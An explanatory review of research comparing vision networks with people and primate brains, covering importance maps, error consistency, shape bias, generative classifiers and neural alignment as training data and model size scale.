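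The adversarially trained network may also have an advantage that has little to do with its strategy. Adversarial training discourages a network from reacting strongly to tiny changes in the pixels, and a gradient map measures these reactions. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports a link between a network's robustness and how closely its maps resemble human explanations. But in Kim and colleagues' tests, adversarial training made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to shape.

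### Do gradients show what a network uses?

A gradient measures the effect of very small changes, so it can miss evidence that the network depends on. Suppose a network's score for "dog" is the evidence from the face plus the evidence from the legs, but can't exceed 1. If each contributes 0.8, the total is above the limit, and a tiny change in either doesn't affect the score. The gradient is zero for both, even though the score depends entirely on them.

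The early Clicktionary study shows how much the choice of method can matter. Linsley and colleagues made maps for a single network, VGG-16, in three ways. Relevance propagation passes the final score back through the layers, giving each unit a share according to its contribution. Sensitivity analysis measures how the answer responds to changes in the pixels, as a gradient does. Class activation mapping replaces the network's last layers with a simpler one that shows which locations support the category. For comparison, the researchers also tested a map of what catches people's attention when they view a picture without a task, which an earlier project had estimated from mouse movements.

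| Map | Correlation with Clicktionary maps |
|---|---|
| Other Clicktionary players | 0.88 and 0.79 |
| VGG-16, relevance propagation | 0.33 |
| VGG-16, class activation mapping | 0.10 and 0.06 |
| VGG-16, sensitivity analysis | 0.03 |
| People looking without a task | 0.14 |

Where two figures appear, they refer to the two rounds of the game. The map of people's attention comes from a third, smaller round that used different photographs.

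VGG-16 looks weakly similar to people by relevance propagation and entirely unlike them by sensitivity analysis. By all three methods, it agrees with people far less than people agree with each other, so the method affects the size of the gap but not whether there is one. The attention map shows that the human result also depends on the task, because the parts of a photograph that draw people's attention are mostly not the ones players choose to help someone else recognise the object.

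Fel and colleagues applied the same gradient method to every network, which makes the comparison fairer, but it could still mislead if gradients are less faithful for newer designs. Some of their own results suggest this may be a problem. For a vision transformer, they also made maps from its attention, the weights it uses to combine information from different patches. These maps had a correlation of 0.39 with people's, whereas the network's gradient score of 28.7% corresponds to about 0.19. After they trained this design to match people's maps, using a method called the neural harmonizer, its gradient score rose to 72.6%, but the correlation for its attention maps barely changed, at 0.38. Fel and colleagues take this to mean that the training changed how the network turns information into a decision, not where it directs its attention. The results also give reason to doubt that either map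 fully captures what the network uses.

Fel's thesis reports that maps of this kind helped real users find models' biases in simple cases but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones. One explanation he considers is that the maps show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there.

### A map that ignores the photograph

Clicks tend to fall near the centre of a photograph, where the subject usually is. To measure how well this tendency alone predicts the clicks, Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map and compared it with the map for each photograph. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the individual maps better than this average map, which does not depend on what is in the photograph.

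This is a serious weakness in the measure, because a network can gain or lose points depending on how much of its gradient falls near the centre, regardless of what it has learned about dogs or shovels. Differences of a few points between networks in the middle of the scale may mean very little.

People's maps reflect much more than a preference for the centre, however. Two players' maps had a correlation of 0.58 when they were of the same photograph, but only 0.18 when they were of different ones. Fel and colleagues think the central tendency comes from where the objects are in ImageNet photographs, not from a habit of clicking in the middle. If so, the average map's success is partly legitimate, since the object is often in the centre. But it also means that the gradient maps of half the networks were worse guides to people's choices than the usual position of objects in photographs.

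### Do clicks show what people use?

The student in ClickMe was a network, VGG-16, and players might have learned to mark whichever parts of an image helped it. This would have made the human maps more like those of an older network, and could have made older designs look more human than newer ones.

Linsley and colleagues found no sign that players learned which parts the network responded to. The average player saw 380 photographs from a set of 1,000 categories, too few to learn this for each category, and didn't know exactly how the clicked parts appeared to the network. The 200 most active players got a correct answer from the network in 53.64% of the first half of their rounds and 53.61% of the second. On ten photographs that both games used, the ClickMe and Clicktionary maps correlated at 0.59, about the same as the 0.55 between the first two rounds of Clicktionary. The strongest reply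 is that Clicktionary showed the decline with only human students, though on 200 photographs instead of many thousands.

A harder objection to answer is that clicks record what people think is important, or what they think would help someone else, rather than what they use themselves. ClickMe players already knew the object's name. They were also playing against the clock, which may have discouraged them from marking grass or sky even if they use the background to some extent when they recognize objects themselves.

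In one test, 120 new participants had to say whether a briefly shown, partly hidden picture contained an animal. One group saw the parts that ClickMe players had marked, and the other saw parts that attract attention when people look without a task. The first group reached its best accuracy when 40% of the marked area was visible, which was just 6% of the whole picture. The second group reached its best accuracy only when the whole picture was visible. The parts that players mark are therefore enough for fast recognition, at least for telling animals from furniture and other objects. People may still use other parts when they can see the whole picture. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, people could recognise most photographs even after small pieces had been shuffled, so they evidently have more than one way to recognise an image.

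### Accuracy or data?

The decline appears across networks that differ in many ways at once, and it is better evidence about accuracy than about data, because most of the networks in the 2022 study were trained only on ImageNet. BagNet33 and DenseNet121 were trained on the same photographs but are 16 points apart on the ClickMe test, so differences in design and training can change the score considerably even when the images are the same.

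The 2025 study included more networks with large-scale training, but the most accurate ones also tend to be larger and have newer designs and training methods. Beyond the peak, the amount and kind of training data no longer predicted how well a network's maps matched people's. The effect of the earlier, larger collection is even harder to isolate because the final training on ImageNet might have changed what a network had learned to rely on.

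Accuracy itself is not necessarily the cause either, since the vision transformer that Fel and colleagues trained with people's maps became both about 4% more accurate on ImageNet and much closer to people. High accuracy seems to indicate how thoroughly ordinary training has exploited whatever predicts ImageNet's labels, some of which are wrong. ClickMe players flagged about 5% of the photographs as poor in quality or mislabelled. A network that scores well may have learned regularities in the photographs or the labelling that people have no reason to use. Fel and colleagues consider it equally likely that recent networks really are better than people on ImageNet and that their gains come at least partly from shortcuts. In 2025, Linsley and colleagues reduced one part of the problem by measuring accuracy with labels that allow for several objects in a photograph, but such labels don't remove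 shortcuts that lead to the right answer.

Web photographs could still be responsible for the general gap between networks and people, because every network in both studies learned from them, including those trained on ImageNet. Neither study trained the same architecture with the same recipe on datasets of different sizes or from different sources and compared the resulting maps, the experiment that could separate the effect of the images from that of other factors.

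## Does more web data make models behave more like people?

Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images can share more of people's mistakes on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet do, and they often rely more on shape. This seems to conflict with the finding that the most accurate networks have importance maps that match people's less well. But the number of training images explains only part of the improvement. The training method, the last stage of training and even the sharpness of the test pictures can change the scores about as much as the number of images does.

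### Measuring shared mistakes

Error consistency compares two observers image by image, looking only at whether each was right or wrong. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never make the same mistake. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

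If the accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and the mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

Suppose a person and a network each recognise 80 out of 100 pictures. By chance, both would be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 76 pictures, κ = (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Both are then wrong on 8 pictures, twice as many as expected by chance but fewer than half of the 20 that each gets wrong. κ would be 1 if all 20 mistakes were on the same pictures and −0.25 if none were.

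*Beyond accuracy* introduced the measure. Geirhos and colleagues named it after errors, although it also counts correct answers, because the few mistakes are the most informative about how strategies differ.

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it an oven, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) explains that on cue-conflict images, any answer other than the shape counts as an error, so error consistency partly overlaps with shape bias on these images.

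A large difference in accuracy also limits the score. Suppose a person is right on 72% of the pictures and a network on 95%, and the person also fails on every picture the network gets wrong. They agree on 77% of the pictures, but 69.8% is expected, so κ is only 0.24. A network that becomes much more accurate than people will therefore score low, whatever its strategy.

### Fifty-two models on distorted pictures

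*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark now known as model-vs-human, which has 17 datasets. Five consist of sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and pictures restyled as paintings. The other twelve contain photographs altered with, for example, noise, blur, low contrast, false colours or rotation. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose from 16 categories, as in the original cue-conflict test.

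The researchers compared these answers with those of 52 models. Of these, 24 were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, eight were self-supervised networks, five were adversarially trained networks and five were vision transformers. The other ten were CLIP and nine convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images.

The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 17 datasets. BiT-M, SWSL and Noisy Student are training methods for large image collections. The figures for people come from a later paper by Wolff and colleagues, and the error consistency for people is the average over pairs of people.

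| Observer | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 1.3 million | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M | 14 million | 65% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 940 million | 68% | 0.21 |
| ResNeXt-101, SWSL | 940 million | 70% | 0.24 |
| EfficientNet, Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.17 |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 400 million pairs | 71% | 0.28 |
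| People | | 72% | 0.43 |

Models trained on more data were clearly more accurate. In a statistical analysis of all 52 models, training on more than ImageNet was also associated with higher error consistency, and this association was very unlikely to be due to chance. CLIP came closest to people, closing about a third of the gap between the standard ResNet-50 and the human average.

The improvement was concentrated in five datasets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs. People were more accurate than the models on these, and the more accurate models also made mistakes that were more like people's. On sketches, CLIP and the SWSL models were among the first to share more mistakes with people than with standard networks. On the other twelve datasets, where models could exceed human accuracy, the more accurate models' mistakes were no more like people's.

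Shape bias also rose, and *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported the closest match to people at that point on the cue-conflict test. Its model, ViT-22B, learned from about 4 billion images and reached a shape bias of 87%, compared with 96% for people, 57% for the earlier CLIP and 21% for a standard ResNet-50. Later that year, an image generator reached 99%.

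### Is it the number of images?

The three ResNet-50 networks in the table suggest that more images alone aren't enough to make a model behave more like people. The network trained on 940 million images is 12 points more accurate than the one trained on ImageNet, but its error consistency is almost the same (0.211 compared with 0.208). The network trained on 14 million images has higher error consistency than both. Their training methods also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, but it shows that a network can learn from about 700 times as many images without making more human-like mistakes overall.

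Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out what made CLIP different. Noisy Student had a training set of similar size but one of the lowest error consistencies. However, it learned partly from labels guessed by another network, while CLIP had text from the web for every image. To test whether better labels explained the difference, they used CLIP to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. This brought no strong improvement on any measure. CLIP's training method wasn't enough either, because a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image network did poorly on most distortions. They concluded that the architecture and the training method had to work together.

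Adversarial training had a similar effect without any extra images. The five adversarially trained networks all used ResNet-50 and ImageNet, and differed in how strongly their training protected them from invisible changes to images. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* reports an error consistency of 0.178 for the network with no protection and 0.240 for the one with the most. That gain is almost as large as the difference between the standard ResNet-50 and CLIP, although the most protected network was slightly less accurate.

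The last stage of training also matters. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) lists three versions of ViT-22B with the same initial training but fine-tuned at different image resolutions. Their error consistencies were 0.197, 0.258 and 0.281, and their accuracies were 84%, 80% and 64% respectively. The wording of the category names also affected CLIP. Averaging over 80 phrasings of each name gave CLIP a shape bias of 57% and an accuracy of 71%. With the single phrasing "A bad photo of a...", shape bias rose to 80% but accuracy fell to 55%.

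In one comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, the content of the training images affected a network's mistakes more than its architecture did. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different designs both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency with each other of between 0.56 and 0.74 on five datasets of sketches, silhouettes and similar pictures. Consistency was lower on all five datasets, between 0.09 and 0.67, for two ResNet-50 networks trained on different images, one on ImageNet and the other on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of paintings. The researchers suggest that networks trained on the same images make the same mistakes because they learn the same shortcuts. If so, adding more images with those shortcuts would have little effect on the mistakes.

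Small differences between models, such as 0.28 against 0.26, may also be noise. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for these scores and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure isn't stable enough to rank the models.

### Does learning to make images help?

Most of these models are discriminative, meaning they learn to tell categories apart. A generative model learns what images look like, usually so that it can make new ones. It might have to learn more about whole objects, because a convincing picture of a cat needs more than realistic fur. Researchers have long debated whether human vision also relies on an internal model of how scenes produce images.

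Jaini and colleagues tested this idea by turning text-to-image generators into classifiers. For the diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion, they added random noise to a test picture and had the model remove it 16 times, each time with a different category in the text prompt. The model's answer was the category whose reconstruction came closest to the test picture. A third generator, Parti, which is not a diffusion model, could directly calculate how probable the picture was for each prompt.

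| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 phrasings | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B, middle version | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |

All three generators had a shape bias within or close to the 92% to 99% range of individual people. Imagen also had the highest error consistency of any model so far. The researchers credited generative training, and diffusion training in particular, though they acknowledged that the models also differed in size, training data, image resolution and text encoder.

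The table supports their conclusion better for shape bias than for error consistency. Only Imagen had higher error consistency than CLIP, and the margin is small for such a noisy measure.

Diffusion models learn from pictures covered in noise, which hides fine texture before it hides the overall form. To test whether this could explain the models' shape bias, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with similar noise. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57% on clean test pictures, and to 78% when the test pictures also had noise. But in the noisy test, accuracy fell from 56% to 43% and error consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.18. The network's mistakes became less human-like even as it relied more on shape, so a higher shape bias doesn't necessarily mean more human-like mistakes.

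### Blurring the test pictures

Unlike the other models, the version of Imagen in the test also accepts only pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, so the researchers had to shrink every picture, which removes fine detail. Wolff and colleagues suspected that this explained Imagen's scores. They tested this idea on an OpenCLIP model, a large CLIP-type vision transformer trained on 2 billion LAION pairs, without training it further. They shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again in one experiment, and blurred it in another.

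| Observer | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk and enlarged | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |

Either change alone raised a discriminative model's error consistency above Imagen's. Blurring also raised the scores of almost all the other models, especially OpenCLIP models. Stronger blur kept increasing shape bias, but error consistency peaked and then fell. Removing coarse structure while keeping fine detail gave low error consistency, so making the pictures harder was not enough by itself.

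The team then searched for the best filter by adjusting how much of each level of detail reached the model. The best filter was again mostly a blur, and it gave an error consistency of 0.38. They fitted it to the benchmark's own pictures and human answers, with no separate test set, so this score is best read as an upper limit for this kind of filter.

The explanation lies in human eyesight. A picture is a mixture of coarse and fine light-dark patterns, and a pattern's spatial frequency is the number of stripes in a given width. Contrast sensitivity at a given frequency is one divided by the lowest contrast at which a person can still see the stripes. The eye's optics and early neural processing weaken fine patterns, and showing a picture only briefly shifts sensitivity further towards coarse ones.

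Wolff and colleagues used a published model of contrast sensitivity to predict how much detail people could see in 200 milliseconds at the benchmark's viewing distance. The blur that best matched the resulting sensitivity curve was about 2.5 pixels wide, the same width that gave the highest error consistency. Using the curve itself as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365, almost as high. The curve came from earlier experiments with striped patterns, so the agreement is good evidence that blurring works by giving the model roughly the detail that people had.

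Part of the gap therefore came from the input, because the networks had access to fine detail that people could hardly use in a fifth of a second. Blurring the images doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't teach a new strategy, but it can force the model to use coarse features it had already learned. The highest scores still came from a model trained on web-scale data, so the result doesn't show that blur can replace such training.

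Shrinking the pictures also doesn't fully explain the generators' shape bias. Jaini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and Parti on pictures of 256 by 256, and both still had a shape bias above 90%. Some other part of their training or processing must reduce their use of texture. But Imagen's advantage in error consistency needs no special explanation if a discriminative model does better on equally small pictures.

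### How high could the score go?

Wolff and colleagues also calculated the best error consistency that any model could achieve on the benchmark. For each condition, they looked for the pattern of right and wrong answers that agreed best with all the participants. The maximum was 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the best possible score falls towards zero.

The maximum is higher than the human average of 0.43 because people make accidental mistakes that others don't share. Suppose three people each get 20 out of 100 pictures wrong. Ten of these are the same for everyone, and the other ten are different for each person. Any two people agree on 80 pictures, with 68 expected by chance, so κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.375. A model that fails only on the ten shared pictures agrees with each person on 90, with 74 expected by chance, so κ = (0.90 − 0.74)/0.26 = 0.62.

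No real model is likely to reach 0.674, because the calculation used the participants' answers to these same pictures, including accidental mistakes that can't be predicted from the pictures. But the blurred OpenCLIP model is still below the human average, and a model that captured what people have in common could score well above that average.

### Mixing two training tasks

The comparison between Imagen and CLIP can't isolate the effect of generative training because the models differ in so many other ways. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the architecture and training images fixed and changed only the training task. They used a type of network that can both name a picture and estimate how typical it is of the training images. If *x* is the picture and *y* is its label, the probability of seeing both together splits into two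 parts:

log *p*(*x*, *y*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) + log *p*(*x*)

The term log *p*(*y* | *x*) rewards the network for naming the picture correctly, as in ordinary supervised training. The term log *p*(*x*) rewards it for assigning higher probability to real pictures than to ones generated from its current weights. The researchers rescaled the two terms so that neither dominated, then weighted the naming term by 1 − α and the picture term by α. They trained 11 versions, from pure naming (α = 0) to pure picture modelling (α = 1), and compared them with people on six tests.

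| Test | Mixture closest to people |
|---|---|
| ClickMe importance maps | α = 0.3 |
| Judging how glossy a surface looks | α = 0.5 |
| Judging which distorted image patch is more similar to the original | α = 0.6 |
| Error consistency on distorted pictures | α of about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Cue-conflict images | α of about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Matching people's uncertainty about small, ambiguous pictures | α = 0.8 |

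Networks trained on a mixture of naming and picture modelling did best every time. The gloss test also changes how we should interpret an earlier result, in which a generative network predicted people's judgements better than a supervised one. With the architecture held fixed, a network trained only on naming did better than one trained only on picture modelling, and one trained on an equal mixture did better than both of the earlier networks.

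It is not very surprising that pure picture modelling (α = 1) never did best, because the network has not learned to name anything and could hardly do well on tests that require categories. The researchers leave it out of one of their shape-bias analyses for this reason. Among the other settings, shape bias kept rising with α, to nearly 0.7 in the best mixtures. The more informative finding is that adding some picture modelling to ordinary supervised training brought the network closer to people on all six tests.

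This shows that the training task can make a network more human-like without more images. But the mixtures had lower error consistency than Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which had much more training data and also learned from text. The method takes a lot of compute and is hard to keep stable, and the researchers had to train on compressed versions of the ImageNet images. A control using the same compression without the mixed training did worse, so compression alone doesn't explain the gains.

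### Which parts belong to the same object?

All these tests except gloss and patch similarity involve naming objects. People also have to work out which parts of a scene belong together. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing 72 students ordinary photographs with two dots on them, one in the centre and the other some distance away. The students had to decide as quickly as possible whether both dots were on the same object. The 255 photographs had four dot positions each, giving 1,020 trials. People were right 90% of the time and answered faster when the dots were on the same object, especially when they were close together.

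To test a model, the researchers trained a small network to answer "same" or "different" using only the model's internal representations of the two patches under the dots. They trained this network on about 30,000 other examples. The table shows the results for vision transformers of the same size.

| Training task | Training set | Accuracy at grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Naming categories | ImageNet | 70.6% |
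| Naming categories | Larger ImageNet collection, then ImageNet | 72.2% |
| Filling in hidden patches, self-supervised | ImageNet | 80.7% |
| DINO, self-supervised | ImageNet | 76.5% |
| DINOv2, self-supervised | Large | 89.0% |
| DINOv3, self-supervised | Large | 91.9% |

The larger collection added less than two points for networks trained to name categories. Both self-supervised networks trained only on ImageNet did better than either of these networks. Data may have helped much more within the DINO family, but its training methods also improved between versions, so the 15-point rise can't be credited to data alone.

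Adeli and colleagues then trained similar readouts to predict how long people took on each trial. DINOv3 again did best, and it reproduced people's faster answers when the dots were on the same object. But it predicted reaction times less well than one half of the participants predicted the other half's. Because the readout learned from people's reaction times, the result shows that DINOv3 contains the relevant information, but not that it groups objects by the same process as people.

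In DINOv3, patches of the same object have similar descriptions. Across the nine models in the study, the more clearly a model separated objects in this way, the better it predicted people's reaction times. The team therefore fine-tuned four classification networks to reproduce DINOv3's pattern of similarities between patches while still classifying ImageNet pictures. The networks' grouping accuracy rose by about 8 to 18 points, and they predicted reaction times better. They needed no web-scale data of their own, although they benefited indirectly from DINOv3's.

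### Are networks and people drifting apart?

These results count against a general rule that networks become less like people as they improve. Several newer models are closer to people in the mistakes they make, how they use shape and how they group objects. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, DINOv2 and another transformer match human perception of texture better than the convolutional VGG-19. This comparison again does not separate the effects of architecture, training task and data.

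The decline in the ClickMe maps may still be real, because those maps concern ordinary photographs. The model-vs-human scores leave out undistorted pictures, on which people and networks make too few mistakes to compare. A model could cope with blur or missing texture much as people do and still use watermarks or backgrounds when they appear in a clear photograph. Noisy Student's results also fit a decline. It was much more accurate than people on the benchmark but shared few of their mistakes. Its accuracy limits how high it could score, but probably not to as low as 0.17.

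The 16 categories restrict what the benchmark can detect. They cover 227 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and a network that confuses two breeds of dog is still correct if it answers "dog". Geirhos and colleagues chose broad categories because most people don't know the names of a hundred breeds. But networks rely more on texture for finer distinctions, so the benchmark may miss differences between their strategies and people's. Most of the distorted photographs also have answers from only four people, although each person saw over a thousand pictures.

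The short viewing time makes for a fairer comparison with networks that process each picture only once. With more time, people would see more fine detail, so the blur that helped the models might no longer be the right one. Wolff and colleagues didn't test this. With longer viewing, people might also make fewer mistakes, a larger share of them would be lapses of attention or slips of the hand, and people would start moving their eyes around the picture.

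## Does more web data make models more like the primate brain?

Training a network on more images at first makes its internal activity better at predicting activity in the visual brain, but the gains shrink. Among the most accurate networks, the match with one important area of the monkey brain gets worse, though nobody has shown that web data are the cause. Large models compare more favourably with recordings from human brains. In all these comparisons, a network can score well while working quite differently from a brain.

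### How researchers score a model against a brain

Signals from the eyes pass through a series of brain areas called the ventral stream. V1, near the start, responds mainly to edges. V2 and V4 come next, followed by inferotemporal cortex (IT), whose activity is enough to identify an object despite changes in its position or angle. Researchers usually record from these areas in macaque monkeys while the animals view pictures, using electrodes that pick up a neuron or a small group of neurons. They then give the same pictures to a network and record the activity in one of its layers.

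No unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so the researchers predict each neuron's response with a weighted sum. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activities of the layer's units for a picture, then

predicted response = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

A program finds the weights that best fit the neuron's responses to most of the pictures, often 90% of them, and uses these weights to predict the neuron's responses to the rest. The test has to use pictures left out of the fitting, because a layer with thousands of units can fit almost any set of responses.

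A model's score is the correlation between its predicted responses and the neurons' actual responses. A neuron doesn't respond identically each time the same picture appears, so researchers estimate the highest correlation that this noise allows and divide by it. A correlation of 0.6 with a limit of 0.8 gives 0.75, so the model explains 0.75², or 56%, of the variance that a model could explain. Researchers usually report the score of the best layer. Anyone can submit a model to Brain-Score, a public ranking that tests models on private data from dozens of experiments on neurons and behaviour.

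### Better recognition once meant better prediction

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded responses at 168 IT sites to 5,760 pictures of computer-generated objects on unrelated backgrounds. They then tested thousands of small convolutional networks on the same pictures. Networks that recognised the objects better also tended to predict IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks from a search for good recognition, although the search did not use the neural data.

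The team then built a larger network that matched human accuracy on these pictures. At a typical site, it explained 48.5% of the explainable variance, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. A hypothetical model based only on each object's correct category predicted IT significantly less well, so the network captured more than the category labels. The result encouraged researchers to expect that better machine recognition would also produce better models of the brain.

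### The match gets worse at high accuracy

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) examined 104 networks on the Brain-Score website and found that the more accurate ones had become worse at predicting activity in inferotemporal cortex in three sets of recordings. The recordings used greyscale pictures unlike ordinary web photographs, which might have put newer networks at a disadvantage.

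The team therefore tested 135 networks on recordings made with colour photographs similar to those in ImageNet. Two monkeys had looked at many points in each photograph, so the recordings showed how strongly the neurons responded to each part of it. The decline appeared again. ResNetv2-152x4, with an ImageNet accuracy of 84.9%, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small ConvNeXt with 74.3%. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and context associated with faces, whereas the best-fitting units in ResNetv2-152x4 responded strongly to backgrounds. The decline also affected the 23 networks trained on more than ImageNet and the self-supervised and adversarially trained ones.

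These recordings are a narrow sample of IT. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, and the electrodes were in regions chosen for their response to faces. The Brain-Score data strengthen the evidence because they cover many more pictures and show a similar pattern. In their 2025 article, Linsley and colleagues report that the best Brain-Score results for IT rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where networks explained roughly half of the neural variance, and then fell. The best results also declined in a comparison of hundreds of networks from the TIMM library. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3, which dates from 2019.

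### Are web data the cause?

Linsley and colleagues split the TIMM networks into a less accurate and a more accurate group at the point where the trend reversed. For each group, they estimated how well several factors explained the match with IT. The factors included architecture type, the numbers of layers and weights, input size, ImageNet accuracy, and whether the network had trained only on ImageNet or also on a larger collection of images or captioned images.

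Among the less accurate networks, those with larger training sets and higher ImageNet accuracy matched the inferior temporal (IT) cortex better. Among the more accurate networks, no design choice explained the differences, including the amount and variety of training data. These results don't show that web data caused the decline in the match to IT. If it had, the accurate networks trained on the most web data would probably match IT worse than the others, and the analysis found no such relationship.

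The analysis doesn't show that web data are harmless either. A factor can have an effect too small or too variable to detect, especially among networks that are already similar. Because accuracy was one of the factors, the analysis might also have missed any effect that extra data had by raising accuracy. As with the importance maps, the final training on ImageNet may have hidden the effect of a larger collection. There was also no comparison group of networks trained without web photographs.

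In 2023, Linsley and colleagues attributed the mismatch between neural networks and the inferior temporal (IT) cortex more to training images and methods than to architecture, because six networks predicted IT responses better after training that also used maps of the image regions important to people. These networks were also trained on ImageNet, so training on web photographs does not in itself prevent a better match.

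### Six hundred networks trained for the purpose

To isolate the effects of data and network size, Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks for *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2025). They varied network size and the number of training images, which ranged from one per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, which has over 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. They tested each network against recordings from the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT. They also measured behavioural alignment, here meaning how closely a network's confusions between objects resembled those of primates.

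They summarised the results with two curves, in which *C* is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × *C*^(−0.16)

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × *C*^(−0.06)

According to these curves, increasing the computation from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations raises neural alignment from 0.35 to 0.42 and behavioural alignment from 0.19 to 0.39. Another hundredfold increase would add only 0.03 to neural alignment but 0.15 to behavioural alignment. The curve for neural alignment levels off at 0.48. Behavioural alignment could in theory become perfect, but even a score of 0.9 would require roughly 10³² operations. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the range they tested.

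Adding images improved alignment more than enlarging the networks did. The researchers estimate that, for the best match with a given amount of computation *C*, the number of training examples should grow as *C*^0.7 and the number of weights as *C*^0.3. Ten times the computation would then call for about five times as many examples, counting repeats, and twice as many weights. Training on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet, produced about as much alignment as the curves from the smaller datasets predicted. Alignment with behaviour and IT improved the most with scale, and alignment with V1 the least. Alignment also levelled off in self-supervised networks.

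This is better evidence about the effect of data than the comparison of ready-made networks, but it covers millions of images, not billions. It also doesn't settle whether alignment eventually declines. The formula for the curves only allows alignment to level off as computation grows, so the curves would not show a decline among the largest networks.

### Larger models and human brains

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) came closer to web scale in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained versions of DINOv3 and compared them with recordings of human brain activity. Eight people had viewed thousands of natural scenes during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where the brain is active by measuring changes in blood flow. Four others had viewed 22,500 pictures during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which shows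 when the brain is active by measuring its magnetic fields.

After training on 1.7 billion images, larger versions of DINOv3 predicted the fMRI recordings better. The average correlation rose from 0.096 for the smallest version, with 21 million weights, to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. The differences were statistically significant but small for a fiftyfold increase in size. The averages are low partly because they include many parts of the brain that respond weakly to pictures. The full DINOv3, with about 7 billion weights, reached a correlation of 0.45 at the best single location. Its average was only 0.09, below that of the smallest version, but this average comes from a separate analysis and may not be comparable.

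Longer training also improved the match, but the model reached half of its final fMRI score in the first 2% of training. By then it had processed about 800 million images, less than half the number in the collection. It matched V1 and other early visual areas first, and the prefrontal cortex only after much more training. The researchers conclude that the largest models trained on the most images are the most brain-like. But they didn't isolate the effect of the collection's size, because "more data" here meant more training steps, many of them on repeated images. Training on everyday photographs also gave a better match than training on satellite or microscope images.

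### Why the results differ

| Study | Brain recordings | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues, 2025 | IT in monkeys | Hundreds of ready-made networks, all with final training on ImageNet | Best match falls at high accuracy |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | V1, V2, V4 and IT in monkeys | Over 600 networks trained for the study, mainly on ImageNet or EcoSet | Match levels off |
| Raugel and colleagues | fMRI and MEG in people | Eight versions of DINOv3 | Match rises with size and training length |

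The studies tested different brain areas, which may explain much of the disagreement. The larger DINOv3 models improved mainly in areas such as the prefrontal cortex, which the monkey studies didn't test, and much less in V1 and V2. A model could therefore become a worse match for IT while its average match across the whole brain improved.

Results for one area of the ventral stream may not hold for another. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports that hand-designed filters predict V1 much better than trained networks do, and that ordinary training with labels adds little to a network with random weights. Adversarial training significantly improved the match with V1 and V2, although it had made no difference in the 2023 study of IT.

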